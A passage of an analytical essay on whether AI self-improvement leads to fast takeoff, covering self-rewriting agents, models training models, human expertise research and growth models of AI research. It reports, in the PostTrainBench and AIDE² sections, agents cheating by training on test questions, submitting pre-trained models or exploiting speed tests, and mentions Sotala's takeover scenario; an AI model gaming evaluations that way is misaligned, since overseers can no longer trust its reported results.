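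The system could not edit the model, the tasks, the scoring or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. In a side experiment, the researchers let it rewrite the parent-selection rule, starting from random choice. In every run, it reinvented a standard method for balancing promising options against untried ones. With its rewritten rules, the average score on paper review and robot rewards was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the hand-written rule. None of these differences was significant.

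When scoring is fixed, a system can run out of room to improve on a test or learn to exploit the test's flaws. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that also searches for better evaluators, but accepts a new one only after checking it against a fixed standard. In *Hyperagents*, progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, possibly because the tasks and scoring never changed.

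### Whether other systems become better improvers

A system's scores over time can't show that its improver is getting better. Suppose an early improver adds 1 point to a weak program and a later one adds 8 points to a different program. The later improver may be better, or the second program may just have been easier to improve. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to give both improvers the same program and the same budget.

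Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, only four compared it with the original improver on a matched budget. The later improver did better in three of these, and the fourth had mixed results. In one of the four, which tested a system called MetaRSI, the original improver raised a program's score by 4.9 points, and the updated improver raised the score of an identical copy by 7.2.

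Chen and colleagues criticised the transfer test in *Hyperagents* for moving the task agent together with the improver. The November 2026 revision of *Hyperagents* meets this objection by including the runs in which only the improver moved.

Research agents are closer to the systems in the takeoff argument. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the scaffold of an agent that does AI engineering. Over eight days it proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while an agent that their company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The main changes were a better way of dividing effort between new ideas and refinements, and a summary that replaced the full history in each prompt.

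These gains held on four outside benchmarks. One of them, improving the code of a physics-based weather model, was unlike any task AIDE² had used to choose its rewrites, and the improved agents found nearly the same good solution in all three attempts. On another unfamiliar task, writing fast code for graphics chips, the share of cases in which the agent exploited the speed test without a matching benefit in real use fell from 55 to 32 per cent. As with hyperagents, the agent was still doing the familiar job of editing code to raise a score, though on new subjects.

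An agent that gets better at research does not necessarily get better at improving research agents. During the eight-day run, the engineers' own agent had proposed all the rewrites. To test whether the improved agent could do this better, Srikanth and colleagues took a version from the middle of the run and had either that version or the engineers' agent improve it further. After 50 steps, the average score was 0.780 when the version improved itself and 0.782 when the engineers' agent improved it. The test showed no sign that the loop had begun to speed itself up, though with only three runs on each side, it could have missed a real difference.

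### Models that train other models

None of these systems changed the model's weights. An AI system that builds its successor also has to train it, which takes more than programming. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) list the other tasks as planning, preparing suitable data, keeping long training runs stable, testing the results and tracking experiments. When they gave an agent written procedures for these tasks, its score at training small models rose from 12.13 to 19.58.

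The usual test is *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), which gives agents a small pretrained model, one benchmark to improve it on and 10 hours with a single chip. The agents have to find their own data and choose their own methods. The table shows average scores across four small models and seven benchmarks.

| Version of the small models | Average score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained, no further training | 7.5 |
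| Pretrained, with a few worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Trained by the best agent (Claude Opus 4.6) | 23.2 |
| Trained by the companies that released them | 51.1 |

A few examples in the prompt, with no training, achieved most of the agent's gain. As in the mathematics test, much of the improvement may have been learning to answer in the required form. Some agents also cheated, for example by training on the test questions or submitting a model that a company had already trained. When an automatic check caught this, the researchers gave the agent the untrained model's score.

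The agents did beat the companies on a few narrow targets. One trained a Google model, Gemma 3 4B, to write correct requests to software tools 89 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version. But Google had trained its version for general use, while the agent trained for one test. Rank and colleagues scored each model only on its target benchmark, so we don't know how its other abilities changed.

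Those agents date from early 2026, and later ones have narrowed the gap with the official versions, though unevenly. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists an agent that raised the small model Qwen3-4B from 4.52 to 30.03, compared with 44.81 for the official version. With SmolLM3-3B, another small model, the same agent reached 22.98, compared with 46.58 for the official version.

### Models that change their own weights

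A few recent experiments let a model change itself directly. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026), a model with 27 billion weights examined its own reasoning and internal activity, then wrote a program that altered some of those weights without ordinary training. The system kept an edit only if it raised the score on a hidden set of mathematics problems. The edited model then wrote the next edit, forming a loop of the kind Good imagined. After five generations, accuracy in mathematics, the subject the model had practised, had risen from 76.30 to 77.75 per cent on a further set of problems.

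*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports a larger effect that did carry over to new tasks. A 27-billion-weight model repaired a damaged copy of itself that could solve almost nothing. Without retraining or access to the original weights, it restored over 80 per cent of the original accuracy on image tasks it had not seen during the repair. But this is a different problem from adding new abilities, because repairing a fault can restore many abilities at once that the model had before the damage.

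*Third Eye* (Dutta, Padala and colleagues, 2026) tests most directly whether gains spread and last. Five small models attempted mathematics or coding problems, corrected some of their mistakes and trained on the corrections that had passed an automatic check. Each updated model then repeated the process. The researchers tested the models on the kind of problem they had practised, on less similar problems in the same field, and on general knowledge. The table shows the average change from the original model across all three tests, in percentage points, for the versions that had looked best after the first update.

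| Model | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −0.25 | −0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.44 | −1.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.28 | −3.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.42 | −5.92 |
| SmolLM3-3B | −3.41 | −7.67 |

The second update clearly harmed SmolLM3 and Llama-3.1-8B, but the results for the two Qwen models are too close to zero to show whether it helped or harmed them. The losses were mostly in the subject the models were practising. In Llama-3.2-3B, the second update lowered accuracy by 6.45 points on the practised kind of problem and 3.88 points on less similar problems, but left general knowledge almost unchanged. Part of the damage again came from the format of the answers. On school arithmetic problems, the test could not extract a number from 15.12 per cent of SmolLM3's answers, up from 4.69 per cent before the update.

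The training method was probably poor. Each update used only two problems, which the model saw 400 times in total, and a better mix of examples might produce gains instead. But training for fewer steps or on more corrections did not clearly help, and accepting updates only if they passed a preliminary test did no better than keeping the original model.

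## Every field needs its own practice and feedback

The systems that rewrote their own code all worked on tasks with a score, which soon showed whether a change had helped. In much other work, such as medicine or management, people find out late or never whether a change helped. This difference is the starting point for the last of the four explanations for narrow gains, which is that most skill is knowledge of a particular field. Even a brilliant learner has to get that knowledge by practising in the field and seeing what happens.

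### What a chess master has learned

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters considered better moves than weaker players did, but about the same number of them, or perhaps fewer. The masters also didn't think further ahead.

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) used a memory test to look for the cause. They showed a master, a good club player and a beginner a chess position for five seconds, hid it and asked them to rebuild it. On positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the researchers put the pieces on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner on real positions. Only three people took part, and later experiments found that strong players usually keep a small advantage on random boards.

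The master's memory was apparently ordinary, but it could store familiar groups of pieces, which Chase and Simon called chunks. Someone who can hold about five groups in mind can remember 20 or more pieces if each group has four or five. Steve Faloon similarly grouped digits by turning them into race times. By the usual estimate, a master knows about 50,000 chunks. Players remember a position less well when it is mirrored, which suggests that they learned each pattern on particular squares.

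Experts in other fields seem to rely on similar stores of patterns. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, describes how an experienced firefighter recognises a typical garage fire and immediately knows what to do, what should happen next and what would be a bad sign. A novice has to reason it out, often badly, because they don't know which details matter. A quick learner might need experience of fewer fires to reach that point, but they can't get that experience from playing chess.

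### When experience improves judgment

Practice improves judgment only if people can find out which of their judgments were right. The psychologist Gary Klein had studied firefighters and admired experts' intuition, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting the errors of intuition. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. Observable signs in the field must reliably predict what will happen, which they call validity. The expert must also have had long practice with quick and clear feedback.

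A nurse can learn to notice that a baby is about to become seriously ill, because the illness has early signs and the nurse soon sees what happens. A trader can't learn to predict a share price from public information in the same way, because other traders would already have acted on any information that reliably predicted the price, and the price would have moved.

Sotala summarises psychologist James Shanteau's review of which professions develop real expertise. Weather forecasters, test pilots and accountants do, while intelligence analysts, court judges and clinical psychologists generally do not. A forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and soon learns whether it rained, whereas an analyst may get a different kind of question each time and never learn the answer.

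Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early-twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches came true. More practice would only have made him more confident, and a faster learner would have reached the same wrong conclusion sooner.

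### Reed's argument about automated AI research

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, makes a similar argument about AI. He thinks that even if AI systems take over AI research completely, they will not quickly become superhuman at everything else. His argument has five steps:

1. Nobody gets good at most things without practice.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most kinds of work.
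3. Learning more from each example won't solve this, because for most tasks the relevant data doesn't exist.
4. Simulations can't supply the data either.
5. AI systems will therefore have to get it by working in the real economy, which takes time.

Reed supports the first step by pointing to the uneven abilities of current models, which seem to be good at whatever they have practised. The experiments on mathematics training suggest that this is mostly right, although some of the gains spread beyond mathematics.

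For the second step, Reed distinguishes a record of work from writing about work. A computer program on the internet is the work itself, so a model that learns to predict programs is learning to write them. For most other jobs, the internet contains descriptions, opinions and advice. Reed compares this to learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. He found that Claude could write convincing strategy advice for the board game Dominion, but doubts that training on commentary could produce a player who wins.

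To support the third step, Reed asks how well models would write programs if the internet had never existed. He guesses that people would have had to spend tens of billions of hours producing examples. He thinks most other tasks now lack a ready supply of examples, and even a learner that gets a thousand times more from each example gains nothing if it has none.

The first of his two reasons for the fourth step is that a system can't tell whether it is improving at a task it doesn't yet understand. It would have to rely on a test, and by Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If a call centre rewards its staff for short calls, for example, calls will get shorter, partly because staff hang up before solving the problem. An isolated AI system could likewise raise its score on a test of running a company without getting much better at running one. Reed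 points out that software maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

His other reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument about markets. Nobody has a list of what millions of customers want, and much of that information appears only when they choose what to buy. If an AI system designs a restaurant and tests it on simulated diners, they will like whatever the simulation assumes they like, so the system can't discover that the assumption is wrong.

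Reed is more persuasive about how long it takes to become good at a particular job than about whether an isolated system could become a better learner. People also start most jobs without examples from that job and learn as they go. An AI system that could do the same would not need data from the job in advance.

### Learning from far fewer examples

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that a trained network usually does badly outside its training, but argues that the procedure for training it transfers well. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, used the same learning algorithm to master both chess and Go, although a network trained on one game can't play the other. Researchers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human brains evolved among hunters, yet they can learn string theory. An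 AI researcher would therefore not have to know accountancy, only how to build a system that learns it from about as few examples as a person needs.

Today's systems are far from that. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of word-like units. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects that the teenager already has nearly two decades of experience of the world, which is comparable to pretraining. Even counting those years, Patel estimates that self-driving systems needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data as the teenager.

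Making models larger would close little of this gap. In the scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, one part of prediction error shrinks as the model grows and another shrinks as the amount of text D grows. When a developer splits a fixed amount of computing optimally between model size and text, the first part is 0.28 ÷ 0.34 times as large as the second, where 0.34 and 0.28 are the formula's exponents for model size and text. An infinitely large model would have none of the first part, so the second could be 1 + 0.28 ÷ 0.34 = 1.82 times as large without raising the total error. Since the second part is proportional to 1 ÷ D^0.28, the model would need 1.82^(1 ÷ 0.28), or about 8.5, times less text, which Patel rounds to ten. The gap is a factor of thousands or more, so closing it requires a different way of learning.

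People are evidence that such a way exists, but not that AI systems will find it quickly. Forethought's examples are also successes that spread because they worked in many fields, so they are little evidence of how often a new algorithm works that widely. DiscoRL's learning rules worked in new games, but not always for smaller agents. AlphaZero's algorithm worked for both Go and chess, but the system still had to practise each game from the beginning.

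Reed doubts that an isolated system could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without real problems to try them on. Forethought proposes developing an algorithm on one set of computer tasks, such as coding and mathematics, and then measuring how fast it learns very different ones, such as a role-playing game or specialist accounting software. Researchers would keep the algorithms that learned the unfamiliar tasks fastest. This seems a good answer to Reed's doubt, because it tests learning ability directly and developers can repeat it as often as they like. But most of these tasks give clear results within minutes or hours. An algorithm that learns quickly from them might still learn slowly in medicine, where a patient may recover months later for unclear reasons.

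### Practice in simulations and records

AI systems can practise far faster than people when they have an accurate simulation. AlphaZero mastered chess after four hours of playing against itself, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. The rules of chess describe everything that can happen in a game, so a simulated game is the same as a real one. The article contrasts chess with self-driving cars, which developers also hoped to improve through repeated practice. That has taken decades because each round takes place on real roads, where companies have to keep people safe.

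Models can also learn to simulate some environments whose rules nobody has written down. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that predicts how a computer will respond to an agent's actions. In one experiment, the researchers used RL to train a model only on text commands to a computer, then tested it on those and on three other kinds of environment.

| What the model had to simulate | Score before | Score after |
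|---|---|---|
| Text commands (practised) | 32.8 | 47.0 |
| Software repair | 52.0 | 63.5 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| Calls to outside tools | 53.5 | 58.5 |

The paper attributes this to general knowledge of how environments respond to actions and how errors spread. But the gains began within ten training steps, and the model had no earlier training as a simulator, so part of the improvement may have come from learning what the job required. Computers also mostly follow fixed rules, so the result supports using simulations for computer work more than for Reed's restaurant.

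Sotala describes another way to practise without acting in the world. Serious chess students spend more time studying old grandmaster games than playing. They predict the next move, look it up and, if they were wrong, try to see what they missed. An AI system could do the same with recorded conversations, forum arguments and scientific papers, predicting what each person will do next and checking the record. It could study huge numbers of them in parallel, all with a care that people can sustain only briefly. Sotala concluded that the need for interaction would not necessarily slow an AI system much, and that a takeover within days or weeks remained plausible.

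Records show only what followed from the choices people made, which is a bigger weakness in negotiation than in chess. If a buyer offers £900 for a used car and the seller accepts, the record doesn't show whether the seller would have taken £800. A system can learn to negotiate about as well as good negotiators by predicting what they do. To do better, it has to find out how people respond to other offers, either by comparing many similar sales or by making the offers itself. Sotala also accepted that fields such as physics would probably need new experiments, but thought an AI system might gain enough power from the fields that were easiest to master.

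### Learning at work and sharing the results

A company could instead record people doing their jobs. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce over 300 years of experience. Some firms would refuse because their knowledge gives them an advantage over competitors. Forethought expects deals that let only the firm that supplied the recordings use the resulting system. It guesses that, after a period of very rapid AI research, AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year.

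Reed told Transformer that this underestimates the delays. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, he would expect to need months of recordings, and he would expect the first attempt to train on them to fail. According to the article, such recordings are also likely to be too unstructured for current methods to use directly. Both objections apply mainly to current training methods. A system that learned as efficiently as an apprentice could presumably learn from the same messy experience.

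AI systems also have an advantage over apprentices because a developer can copy a trained model as many times as the available chips allow, whereas each new surgeon has to learn surgery from the beginning. The copies can save records of their work, and the developer can train the next version on all of those records. Forethought expects AI systems to learn new techniques partly by practising in parallel across thousands of copies. Patel notes that developers can spread the cost of learning a skill over billions of uses, so a model can be worth training even if it learns extremely inefficiently.

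Suppose a lawyer handles 50 cases a year. A thousand copies of an AI lawyer working at the same pace could handle 50,000 in a year, which would take one person a thousand years. But if each case takes three years to reach a verdict, the copies will wait three years for the first results, just as a person would. They will then have many results to learn from. If those results are misleading, as they were for the typhoid doctor, all the copies can learn the same mistake.

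### How companies build practice for AI models

For now, developers are buying practice one field at a time. Much of it is in RL environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks, tools and a way to grade the result. Reed cites an account by Mechanize, which builds these environments, in which one engineer spends about a week on an environment that corrects a single weakness in a leading model.

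Other companies hire people to demonstrate their work or write marking schemes. Patel found job ads seeking specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files and lawyers to write realistic company filings. He says each skill requires at least hundreds of experts. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build example financial models.

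Spending more money doesn't always get AI models more practice. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds training environments for AI developers, including some that teach models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Few people are good enough at such attacks to design the tasks, and McIntyre told Transformer that anyone who tries to expand too quickly will "just produce slop".

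*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) measures how far the benefits of this sort of practice spread. The researchers trained a small language model separately in each of six social environments and tested it in all six. Two involved haggling over prices. Practice in the first raised the model's score in the second from 0.174 to 0.491, and practice in the second raised its score in the first from 0.318 to 0.502. These were the largest gains between any two environments. Practice in either of two tasks about dividing up goods also improved the model's score in the other, but by less. Practice in some environments had broader benefits, but the clearest pattern, as in the human experiments, was that practice helped most with similar tasks.

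Some improvements in data need no experts. In MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that developers have become much better at collecting and filtering web text, and that they need only chips to study how to do this. An automated researcher could continue that work and get more out of existing text, but it would not produce a record of work that nobody has written down.

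The spending on experts is good evidence that current models need practice in each field, but weaker evidence that future models will. Companies want reliable products soon, and paying an engineer for a week may be the cheapest way to fix a fault, even if a better learning algorithm would eventually make that work unnecessary.

### Whether progress is slower where results are hard to check

If feedback is the main limit, AI should improve fastest where checking is quick and reliable. Its rapid progress in mathematics and programming fits this. A developer can have a model produce many mathematics problems and solutions, then train the next model on those that pass a check. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, usually within seconds, whereas nobody can check a company strategy that quickly or clearly.

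But mathematics and programming also have many written examples and attract a lot of investment, so their lead has several possible causes. Some tasks are easy to check but still difficult for AI. Anyone can see whether a robot has dropped a cup, yet Patel reports that millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough to teach robots complex, open-ended work. Models are also worse at counting objects in pictures than at mathematics, although a count is as easy to check as a sum. Quick checking helps, but a learner also needs suitable examples and attempts that take little time and money.

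A fairer comparison applies two standards to the same work. The SWE-bench solutions that Reed mentions all passed automatic graders, but maintainers would have rejected almost half of them. The subject and the models are the same, so a lack of text or investment in programming doesn't explain the difference. The difference suggests that models have improved more at what developers measure automatically than at what maintainers want. Some rejections may be over things like house style, which a model could learn from more examples.

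Some AI research is also hard to check. Forethought acknowledges that there is far less data on choosing promising research projects than on writing code, and that this could significantly delay the automation of AI research. An automated researcher would also make its own training out of date. Models learned how the transformer works from millions of explanations and programs that people have written. If an AI system invents a replacement, no such material will exist. The system could write its own, but that would take time and computing. Forethought expects this to slow AI research without stopping it, partly because AI researchers can see at once where their systems fail at AI research.

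### What would hold back any learner

No learner can use information that doesn't exist yet. For example, people have to take a drug meant to slow ageing for years before anyone knows how well it works, and a better researcher could shorten the wait only by finding an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result. Similarly, no one can learn what customers like before the customers have decided. Any learner can also go wrong when its feedback rewards something other than the intended result.

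People have further limits that an AI system need not share. Each person has to learn a field separately, from the cases they can see in one career. According to research that Sotala cites, people imagining how a situation will develop can handle only about three causes and six steps. They are also inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein describe a pooled analysis of 136 studies that compared experts' judgments with those of simple formulas or other mechanical methods. The mechanical methods did better in 63 studies and the experts in only 8, with no clear difference in the other 65. Kahneman and Klein think formulas have an advantage when the signs are weak, because formulas detect weak signs more reliably and use them the same way every time.

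A field that people find unpredictable may be more predictable for a better learner. Weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. Sotala expects AI systems to find useful patterns in some fields where human experts do little better than novices, though no learner can find patterns where none exist.

AI systems therefore also need practice in each field, but people take years partly because of human limits. A system that excelled at AI research but had never practised law would still have to learn law. With good records and an efficient way of learning, it might do that in weeks. But in fields where results take years, it would have to wait for many of the same results as everyone else.

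## What this means for arguments about takeoff

If training so rarely makes people better learners, AI systems might have the same trouble when they try to improve themselves. This argument has four premises:

1. People are general intelligences.
2. They have tried to raise their own learning ability.
3. They have mostly failed.
4. Whatever stopped them will also stop AI systems.

If all four premises are true, AI systems will mostly fail too. Premise 4 is easy to leave unstated, but without it we can't draw conclusions about machines from the human record.

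### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet made a version of this argument in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He thought a person's intelligence depends on their body, their upbringing and their civilisation's tools and knowledge, as well as their brain. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up in the wild may never learn to speak. He argued that if brains were what held people back, people with exceptionally high IQs would be solving the great unsolved problems, and in practice they don't.

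Chollet expected that it would take a civilisation, working over a very long time, to build AI more intelligent than a person. He then asked whether that AI could build something greater than itself, and answered, "No, no more than any of us can."

Chollet did think civilisation constantly gets better at solving problems, through books, computers and science, but only at a steady pace, because new bottlenecks keep appearing. In his view, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as it had between 1900 and 1950. So he rejected premise 3 for civilisation as a whole, and argued that self-improvement is too slow to be an explosion.

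In his reply, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky accepted that any learner needs some experience of its surroundings, but saw no reason to think it needs much. He argued that an AI system might take three days to learn to use an octopus's body, which would hardly matter. His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed everything people had learned about the game, which no person could have done alone.

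Yudkowsky also thought exceptional people were poor evidence about machines. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster, so his career is not evidence of what such a brain could do. Using him to judge machines would be like concluding from the cleverest chimpanzee that no human would ever walk on the Moon. As for steady progress, Yudkowsky pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially. He broadly agreed that recent science has not sped up, but blamed human bureaucracies.

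Yudkowsky is right that differences between people don't set a limit for machines. The comparison with chimpanzees shows that a large gap in ability is possible, but it's little evidence of how quickly AI could open one. AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence, because a computer can simulate Go perfectly but not most sciences.

Yudkowsky had an earlier reason for rejecting the comparison with people. In 2008, he described recursion as an AI system being given the problem "redesign your own cognitive algorithms". People have never been able to do this, so they don't improve themselves recursively in this strong sense. This removes much of the human evidence against an intelligence explosion, but also means human history contains no example of such self-improvement succeeding.

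### How the causes of the human limit affect the argument

Of the four proposed causes, the fixed brain weakens the argument most. People have tried memory exercises, logic lessons and extra years of school, but nobody has tried doubling the size of an adult's brain or giving it a new learning rule. Premise 2 is therefore true only of a weak kind of self-improvement, and premise 4 doesn't follow, because developers routinely change the size and learning rules of AI systems.

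If there is no single general ability, people failed to raise it because it doesn't exist. That undermines premise 1, at least in the sense the argument needs. An AI system would have no such ability to raise either, but it could still improve many separate abilities, as Hanson's view of intelligence as a collection of tools suggests.

The other two causes give premise 4 some support. Language models also learn skills partly in specific pieces, since training on mathematics helped some of their other abilities and harmed others. And, as Reed argues, too little practice and feedback would hold back any learner. But neither cause does much to stop an AI system from getting better at AI research itself, because it can practise that research directly and many small experiments give a clear result within hours.

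Premise 3 is also too strong. Learning to read makes people much better learners, and switching from rereading to self-testing helps in many subjects. But people have not found an improvement that leads to further improvements of the same size.

The argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that an AI system's gains at research would spread to everything else, but it doesn't show that AI systems will fail to improve themselves.

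### Why faster AI research is not the same as broad ability

People often confuse the claim that AI research will speed itself up with the claim that the resulting systems will be superhuman at nearly everything. The first could be true even if the systems improved only at AI research, but the second requires them to improve in fields like law, surgery and diplomacy too.

How much self-improvement in research raises an AI system's other abilities depends on transfer. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a system goes through 20 rounds of self-improvement, and each round raises its research skill by 10 per cent. Compounded, its research skill grows 6.7-fold. If half of each gain transfers to another ability, such as legal work, that ability rises by 5 per cent a round and grows 2.7-fold overall. If a tenth transfers, it rises by 1 per cent a round and grows 1.2-fold.

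| Share of each gain that transfers | Other ability after 20 rounds | Rounds until the other ability has grown 6.7-fold |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.7-fold | 20 |
| Half | 2.7-fold | about 39 |
| A tenth | 1.2-fold | about 192 |

Nobody has measured this share for AI research. The nearest figure comes from a model that Huan and colleagues trained on mathematics by RL. Its relative gain on other reasoning tasks, excluding one unreliable planning test, was about 15 per cent of its gain in mathematics. At that rate, the other ability in the example would grow 1.3-fold in 20 rounds. But this result comes from one fairly small model, and AI research may draw on a wider range of skills than mathematics problems do.

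The share of each gain that transfers may also fall over time. Part of what transferred in the AI experiments was learning to answer in a usable form or to keep good records, which a system can learn only once. If half of each gain transferred for the first five rounds and a tenth for the other 15, the other ability would grow 1.5-fold.

But research gains can also reach other fields without transfer. As Chalmers noted, a system can build another system with the ability it lacks. A system that is 6.7 times better at AI research could train a legal model, or design a learning algorithm that needs fewer legal cases, if it had suitable cases to work with.

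The claim about AI research also depends on some transfer, because a system might become excellent at writing fast code and still be poor at deciding which experiment to run. The improvers in *Hyperagents* helped with a new subject, but only by doing the same editing job as before.

### When each improvement speeds up the next

Suppose AI systems take over all AI research and the number of chips stays the same. All further progress then has to come from software. Models of this situation measure software efficiency, the amount of useful work AI systems can get out of a given amount of computing power. If it doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research.

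Whether progress then speeds up depends on a number usually written as r. It is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Good ideas tend to get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the one before. To be exact, it takes 2^(1/r) times as much. Since the AI systems now work twice as fast, the time needed changes by a factor of

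2^(1/r) ÷ 2.

Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, but the systems do that research twice as fast, so the pace stays the same. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes only 1.78 times as much research as the last, and so 11 per cent less time. If r is 0.8, each takes 2.38 times as much research and 19 per cent more time.

The table shows how long ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) would take if the first took six months and r never changed.

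| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | about 9,000 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | about 12 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | about 3 years |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | about 15 months |

Those values span the range that researchers consider plausible. *Estimating Idea Production* (Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, 2024) estimated r at about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program whose development is unusually well documented. For AI software in general, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, 2025) gave a best guess of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It estimated about a 60 per cent chance that full automation would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would produce more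 than ten.

The best estimate of r is only slightly above 1, so a small error could mean the true value is below 1. The estimate may be too high because researchers have to use data from years in which computing power was also growing fast. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured progress in algorithms appears only in large models. If this is right, some of the progress credited to research came from having more chips, and r would be lower if the number of chips stayed the same.

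r can't stay above 1 forever, either. At 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about four and a half years, which is impossible. i-SCOOP's *From AGI to ASI inside Google DeepMind's roadmap to superintelligence*, a summary of a report by the company, describes growth of this runaway kind as one possibility. The other is an S-shaped curve, in which progress speeds up and then levels off because experiments, chip factories or the economy can't keep pace. For a fast takeoff, r has to stay above 1 for long enough, and nobody knows where it would start to fall.

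### Whether computing power limits the pace

The usual objection to these models is that researchers need experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Suppose a project takes 100 days: 80 for thinking and programming, and 20 for waiting on experiments. If AI does the thinking and programming 100 times faster, that part takes less than a day, but the whole project still takes almost 21 days. The project is nearly five times faster, and it can't get more than five times faster however fast the AI works. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

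In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky imagined a similar case, in which AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster but their computers stayed the same. He guessed that they might make progress 50 times faster, partly by choosing smaller experiments that finished sooner. To finish the 100-day project 50 times faster, in two days, they would have to cut its 20 days of waiting by at least nine tenths. That may be possible for some questions, but small experiments can mislead. The transformer's advantage, for example, would have looked modest in small models.

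Economists describe the disagreement as being about whether research effort can substitute for computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure this with data from leading AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They found that extra researchers could easily make up for a shortage of chips in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another that accounted for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier. The data are not enough to tell which version is right.

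In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI now improves AI but argues that losses in the process will prevent a fast takeoff. For recursive self-improvement, he says, each model must help make the next in a closed loop, each improvement must lead to a bigger one, and friction must not build up. He expects three kinds of friction.

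Lambert thinks the research that AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at raising a single score, such as how accurately a model predicts a set of texts, but a model with a better score isn't always more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that more than 90 per cent of the difficulty in a model's later training comes from gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially from doing so without damaging the model's other abilities. This fits the experiments in which training on mathematics made models worse at using tools.

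He also expects diminishing returns from adding agents, because copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas and people have to direct them. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, but few can find useful work for 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. The last friction is that companies have limited money and chips, and their leaders are unlikely to let an AI system decide how to use billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

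Two of these frictions depend on people being in charge. An AI system that was good at managing other agents could find work for the 300, and leaders might give it more chips once it had a good record. The similarity of the copies is a harder problem, since replacing the human manager wouldn't give them different ideas. Lambert also thought the final bottleneck would be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take.

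An AI system that chose experiments better than those researchers would ease both problems, because choosing well has much the same effect as having more chips. But even a perfect researcher has to run some experiments. If an expert needs 20 runs to answer a question and a perfect researcher needs one, better choices can reduce the computing needed to answer it by at most a factor of 20.

### How much AI has sped up AI research so far

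*When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on an expert workshop in July 2025 and describes two views of AI's growing role in research. Some observers saw it as a sign that full automation and rapid acceleration were coming, while others saw an ordinary extension of existing software tools. AI companies and outside researchers have since tried to measure AI's effect on research.

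Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", where "end-to-end" refers to the whole process of producing a better model. It also found that AI was automating some parts of that process, with people still involved.

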